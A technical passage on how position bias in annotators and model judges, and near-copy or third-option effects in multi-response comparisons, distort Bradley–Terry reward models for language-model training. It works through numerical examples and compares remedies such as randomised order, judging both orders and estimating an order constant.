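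Random order therefore mostly adds noise to the labels. The better response still wins more than half the time, because its position helps it as often as it hurts it. The developer needs about 10 per cent more labels to detect the difference, since the win rate falls from 73.1 to 72.0 per cent, slightly closer to 50. Later training should also change little. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, and shrinking all rewards by 6 per cent has the same effect as raising that penalty by about 6 per cent.

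Larger differences shrink by a slightly smaller proportion. With the same b, a true difference of 4 becomes 3.88, a loss of 3 per cent. A stronger position bias distorts the scores more. If b is 2, a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.45 and a difference of 2 to 1.05. If three responses were spaced 1 apart, each neighbouring pair would then appear 0.45 apart and the outer pair 1.05 apart. No set of scores can match all three gaps, because the two smaller ones add up to only 0.90. Cai and colleagues note that, more generally, choices averaged over both orders usually don't fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores.

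### When order is tied to the source

Order bias does more damage when responses from one source tend to appear in the same position. Suppose a developer compares answers from two equally good language models, X and Y. X's answer comes first in 80 per cent of the pairs, and b is again 0.5. X then wins 57.3 per cent of the comparisons, and the recovered difference is 0.30 in X's favour.

The reward model's input doesn't show that annotators saw X's answers first, but X's answers may have recognisable features. If X writes longer answers or uses more headings, the reward model can fit the labels by giving higher scores to answers that are longer or have more headings. A language model trained with that reward model would then learn to write like X, even though the annotators had no preference for X's style. Collecting more comparisons in the same way wouldn't remove the bias, but it would make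 the developer more confident in the biased result.

Order can reverse a result. If Y's answers are better by 0.3 but always come second, the recovered difference is −0.2, so X's answers seem better.

Something like this may have happened in HelpSteer2. If stronger models wrote more of the second responses and annotators also favoured what they read last, the labels exaggerate the stronger models' advantage.

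### Evaluators that can learn place

A reward model that scores one response at a time can't favour whichever response comes first in a comparison, because it gives each response the same score in either position. It can still have learned a preference for length or headings from biased labels, as in the example of X and Y.

An evaluator that reads both responses together can learn to favour the response in a particular position. Model judges read responses this way, as do the "Pairwise Justifier" models that Wang and colleagues trained to name the better of two responses. Most versions of these models write a justification first.

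Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, describes an evaluator whose position bias was mistaken for accuracy. The evaluator was a small network that used the internal activity of a language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 95.2 per cent accuracy. The order of the replies was random in training, but the preferred reply always came first in the test, so an evaluator that always chose the first reply would have scored 100 per cent.

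When Kirin repeated the test on 8,552 pairs, the evaluator was right 94.9 per cent of the time when the preferred reply came first and 19.2 per cent when it came second. In 75.8 per cent of the pairs, it chose the first reply in both orders.

To find out what the evaluator had learned about the replies themselves, Kirin separated its scores into two parts. Let s(x, y) be its score when reply x comes first and y second, with a positive score meaning that it chooses x. If c is the reply the person preferred and r is the other one, the parts are

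$$\text{content} = \frac{s(c,r) - s(r,c)}{2}, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{s(c,r) + s(r,c)}{2}$$

For example, the score might be 1.5 when the preferred reply comes first and 0.9 when it comes second. The evaluator chooses the first reply both times, but less strongly when that reply is the worse one. The content part is 0.3, which correctly favours the preferred reply, and the order part is 1.2.

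The content part was positive in 64.7 per cent of pairs, a figure Kirin calls the order-independent accuracy. This is well above chance but far below the original claim. Testing each pair once in a random order would have given 57.1 per cent, the average of the results in the two fixed orders. Randomizing the order therefore keeps position bias from inflating the result, but the bias still causes errors when it overrides a weak preference for the better reply.

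The original paper also reported that accuracy rose sharply and then collapsed as training continued. The new results support a different explanation. Each row of the table represents one more pass through the training data.

| Pass | Accuracy with preferred reply first | Order-independent accuracy | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
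| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

What the evaluator had learned about the replies hardly changed after the first pass, but its preference for the first position rose and then fell. The original paper's headline figure came from the pass at which that preference was strongest. Randomising the order in training removed any lasting benefit from favouring the first position, but didn't prevent a temporary bias. Kirin did not retrain the evaluator, so the results don't show how often such a bias would appear.

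The first version's check for order effects could not detect a constant position bias. It swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the two sets of scores, which suggested that the evaluator followed the replies when they changed places. The evaluator could have had a much larger position bias and still passed, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

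An evaluator can read both replies without having a position bias if its designer builds in the symmetry. Kirin tested a network that calculates a score g for each order and subtracts one from the other:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,g(A,B) - g(B,A)\,]$$

Swapping the replies only changes the sign of the result, so the network ranks the same reply higher in either order. It was right on 65.6 per cent of the pairs, compared with 64.9 per cent for a similar network that scored each reply separately. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points, so processing the replies together helped little, if at all.

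The HelpSteer2 results also give little reason for a reward model to read both responses at once. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5 and the best Pairwise Justifier scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues trained both from the same language model on the same comparisons. The results leave open whether reading both responses helps newer judges that reason at length about the differences between them.

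### What each remedy removes

The simplest remedy is to randomise the order of every pair. This requires no extra judgments, and it prevents the most harmful kind of error by breaking the link between order and source. Order still affects individual judgments, which adds noise to the data. Randomisation balances the order only on average, so a small data set may still happen to show one source first more often.

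Judging every pair in both orders balances the positions exactly but requires twice as many judgments. The benefit also depends on how the developer combines the two results. In the example with a difference of 1 and b at 0.5, a model judge might give the better response a probability of 81.8 per cent in one order and 62.2 per cent in the other. Averaging the probabilities gives 72.0 per cent, the same blurred figure as before. The corresponding log odds are 1.5 and 0.5, and averaging them recovers the difference of exactly 1. A developer with access to the judge's probabilities should therefore average the log odds, at least if the judge behaves as the model assumes. Kirin's content part does the same with raw scores.

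Xu, Liu and colleagues use their judge, Rubric-ARM, to train another language model. To balance order, the judge compares each new response with a reference response in both orders. The new response earns a reward of 1 if it wins both times, one half if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times. A judge that went entirely by position would give every response one half, so the language model would learn nothing from it. The researchers also credit shuffling the responses while training the judge with reducing its position bias, but the judges they compared it with differed in other ways too.

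Another option is to judge each pair twice and discard it if the verdicts disagree. Xu, Liu and colleagues do this when they use the judge's choices as training examples instead of rewards. The Bradley–Terry model with an order term gives a surprising result here. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds that both favour A rather than B are

$$e^{(s_A - s_B + b)} \times e^{(s_A - s_B - b)} = e^{2(s_A - s_B)}$$

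If a developer shows each pair to a judge in both orders and keeps only the pairs where the judge prefers the same response both times, the order effect cancels, but the score difference doubles. Suppose the better response scores 1 higher on the log-odds scale, and appearing first adds 0.5. The developer then keeps 57.8 per cent of pairs, and the better response wins 88.1 per cent of them, which corresponds to a difference of 2. A reward model trained on these pairs ranks the responses correctly but is too confident. A developer who knows this can halve the differences.

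When a judge is set to give the same answer every time, swapping the order of a pair changes its verdict only if the difference in quality is smaller than the judge's bonus for position. Discarding the pairs whose verdicts change therefore removes all the close ones. The reward model then learns only from easy comparisons and has to extrapolate to fine distinctions.

In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give some idea of the downside. They had Llama 2 models judge each pair of responses several times, with each response in each position equally often, and dropped the pair unless one response led by at least two votes. The table shows the results for a 13-billion-parameter judge on about 45,000 prompts that asked for helpful answers.

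| Votes per pair | Pairs kept | Accuracy of the resulting reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17,992 | 74.5% |
| 6 | 19,141 | 75.9% |
| 8 | 19,259 | 75.9% |

More than half of the pairs were lost, some because the judge's answers did not follow the required format. With six votes, a judge with 70 billion parameters kept about two-thirds of the pairs. Eight votes worked no better than six for either judge.

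In a separate comparison on the same kind of prompt, the reward model's accuracy was 80.0 per cent with voting and 64.8 per cent without it. But the voting procedure repeated the judgments, balanced the order and removed doubtful pairs, so Bao and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain came from balancing the order. Judges with a weaker position bias than these Llama 2 models would probably gain less.

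A developer can also keep all the labels and estimate b along with the scores. This recovers the true difference if the model is right, but the comparisons must contain enough information to tell b apart from quality. Cai and colleagues work out when they do. Suppose a judge compared A with B, B with C, and A with C, with the response named first in each pair also shown first. The log odds of A over B, plus those of B over C, minus those of A over C, are then

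$$(s_A - s_B + b) + (s_B - s_C + b) - (s_A - s_C + b) = b$$

The scores cancel, leaving only the effect of order, even though the judge never saw a pair in both orders. We can also find the order constant, b, by showing a pair in both orders and adding the log odds that the judge prefers the first response shown each time, which sum to 2b.

The method fails in the case where it would be most useful, when the developer compares only X's answers with Y's and always puts X's first. Raising all of X's scores by b then fits the data exactly as well as a preference for whichever answer comes first, and collecting more data of this kind can't separate the two explanations.

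Cai and colleagues compared whole language models, each of which took part in many comparisons. In an ordinary set of preference labels, each response may appear in only one pair. In that case there are no triangles like the one above, and the developer would need to randomise the order or show at least some pairs in both orders. A modest sample of swapped pairs might be enough to estimate b for a judge, and the developer could then include b when training on the remaining pairs.

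In one test on real data, Cai and colleagues used five order-sensitive judges and showed only 5 per cent of the comparisons in the reverse order. Scores that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while scores that allowed for it remained stable. Adding eight artificial judges that chose purely by position widened the gap. These experiments ranked language models and did not train a reward model. The method also assumes that a judge's position bias, b, is constant, but some judges favour different positions on different tasks, so a developer might need to estimate b separately for each task.

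Finally, annotators or judges can rate each response without seeing the other, so neither can gain from its position. Separate ratings bring other problems, such as drifting standards and scales too coarse to distinguish similar responses, but they need not produce a worse reward model. A model trained only on the HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, slightly above the 91.5 of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. However, the HelpSteer2 annotators could see both responses when they rated them, so position could still have affected their ratings.

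The table compares the remedies in the example where the true difference is 1. The figures hold if b is constant and repeated verdicts are independent.

| Remedy | Recovered difference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the order | 0.94 | Some blur |
| Judge both orders, average probabilities | 0.94 | Twice the judgments |
| Judge both orders, average log odds | 1.00 | Twice the judgments, and needs probabilities |
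| Drop inconsistent pairs | 2.00 | Twice the judgments, and loses 42% of pairs |
| Estimate the order constant | 1.00 | Needs suitable comparisons |
| Rate responses separately | Depends on the scale | Coarse ratings and possible drift |

For most developers, randomising the order is the obvious first step, because it takes almost no effort and deals with the worst problem. Judging each pair in both orders makes more sense for a model judge than for people, because a second verdict from a model is cheap and won't be influenced by the first.

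### Near-copies among the responses

A reward model can also go wrong because of which responses an annotator sees together, even if their order has no effect. When she picks the best of several responses, the usual training method extends the Bradley–Terry formula to the whole set:

$$P(y \text{ is chosen from } Y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in Y} e^{r(y')}}$$

This is Luce's rule again, and it fails for near-copies, as it did for the red and blue buses.

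*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how including near-copies of an answer in a comparison can reverse a reward model's ranking. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 per cent prefer another. If annotators see one of each, the popular answer wins 60 per cent of the time and gets the higher score. If they instead see two near-copies of the popular answer and one of the other, the majority splits its choices evenly, so the popular answers get 30 per cent each and the unpopular one gets 40. To match these shares, the reward model must score the unpopular answer higher by log(4/3), or about 0.29.

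Everybody in this example has fixed preferences and follows them. The mistake comes from the formula, which treats each near-copy as a separate competitor.

The problem can arise without anybody choosing the sets deliberately. If a language model writes popular answers more often than unpopular ones, most sets will contain several popular answers. Xu, Dong and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with two kinds of answer, the trained model ends up producing only the less popular kind if the majority's share is smaller than

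$$F = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{n}}{1 - \zeta^{n} - (1-\zeta)^{n}}$$

where ζ is the proportion of popular answers the original model writes and n, at least 3, is the number of answers in each set. F is the average proportion of popular answers in the sets that contain both kinds. In effect, people must choose the popular kind more often than they would by picking an answer at random from those sets.

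If the original model writes the popular kind of answer 80 per cent of the time, that kind earns the higher score only if the majority preferring it exceeds 60 per cent with three answers per set, about 66 per cent with four and about 76 per cent with eight. With pairs, any majority is enough, because a mixed pair always contains one answer of each kind. For larger sets, the required majority rises as the original model writes popular answers more often. In simulations with a majority of 60 per cent, training on pairs led to popular answers, while training on larger sets led to unpopular ones. The same happened with direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

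Xu, Dong and colleagues also tested a real reward model, based on a small version of PaLM 2. They used one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators. The researchers asked it to choose a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent, and it chose GPT-4's answer in about 70 per cent of cases.

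When each training example had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. When each example had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it did so in less than half. This fits the theory, because GPT-4's three answers together won about 70 per cent of the time, less than the 75 per cent expected from random picking. Each one won only about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the single answer from GPT-3.5.

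The experiment shows that the error can occur in a working reward model, but not how common the error is, because it used a single question, simulated annotators and sets with a fixed three-to-one imbalance. A developer can avoid the error by asking annotators for a full ranking and splitting it into pairs. An annotator who prefers informative answers would rank all three of GPT-4's answers above the short one, so each of the three would beat the short answer in about 70 per cent of their comparisons.

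Comparing responses in pairs doesn't prevent bias in every training method. Some methods score a response by the probability that a language model gives it. If 60 per cent of people prefer one idea to another, such a method makes each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the unpopular one. With 10 wordings of each, the model expresses the popular idea 60 per cent of the time, but if the unpopular idea has 100 wordings, the odds are 15 to 100 and the figure falls to 13 per cent. Xu, Dong and colleagues suggest that this could favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them, but they did not test this on real language models.

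### When a third response changes the winner

Adding a response can also reverse a result when none of the responses are near-copies, because a reward model combines the preferences of different people. In the earlier voting example, three people rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If they compare only A and B, A wins by three to two. If they also compare both with C, A beats C by three to two and B beats C by five to none, so B has seven wins in total and A has six.

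When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their total wins. B has seven, A has six and C has two, so B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A about 58 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent of these people prefer B to A. A language model trained to maximise this reward would produce B.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind in a simulation. With two options, R and B, the trained model nearly always chose B, which the majority preferred. After the researchers added a third option, G, the model nearly always chose R. A voting method called a maximal lottery chose B in both cases. This method picks an option at random, using probabilities chosen so that no other option would beat the lottery by majority vote on average.

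This problem is closer to Arrow's condition for groups than to Luce's rule for individuals, because nobody in the example changes their mind about A and B when C appears. Whether the result is an error depends on what the developer wants. She might reasonably favour B because nobody ranks it last, but she should know that the result depends on having included C.

### Could a response act as a decoy?

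A decoy would have to change how an individual annotator compares two other responses. Suppose she is undecided between a short, clear answer and a long, detailed one, and the set also includes a copy of the short answer with a mistake. The short answer is plainly better than the copy, and this might give her a reason to rank the short answer above the long one, as in the shopping experiments.

Splitting her ranking into pairs would not remove this effect, because she would have seen the flawed copy while comparing the short and long answers. If decoys raised the short answer's share from 50 to 55 per cent, the reward model would learn a reward difference of 0.20 in its favour.

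Neither *RLHF and IIA* nor *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* measured a decoy effect. The theoretical examples in *RLHF and IIA* assume that people have fixed preferences, which rules out the effect. In the Oppenheimer experiment, GPT-4 could in principle have responded to a decoy, but the added answers were ordinary alternatives, not worse copies of a particular answer. GPT-4's answers received about 70 per cent of choices whether there were two answers or four.

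The effect may be small or absent. Two long answers usually differ in many ways, so an annotator may not notice that one dominates the other. She may also have a clear preference between the original two already.

A direct test would randomly assign annotators to rank the short and long answers alone, with a flawed copy of the short one, or with a flawed copy of the long one. The researcher would compare how often the short answer ranked above the long one in each group. She would also randomise the positions, because adding a third response can change where the other two appear. If she found an effect, its importance would depend on which answers had flawed copies. Flawed copies that helped all kinds of answer equally would mostly add noise, as random order does, but a language model that often produced flawed versions of its own good answers could gain an advantage over other models.
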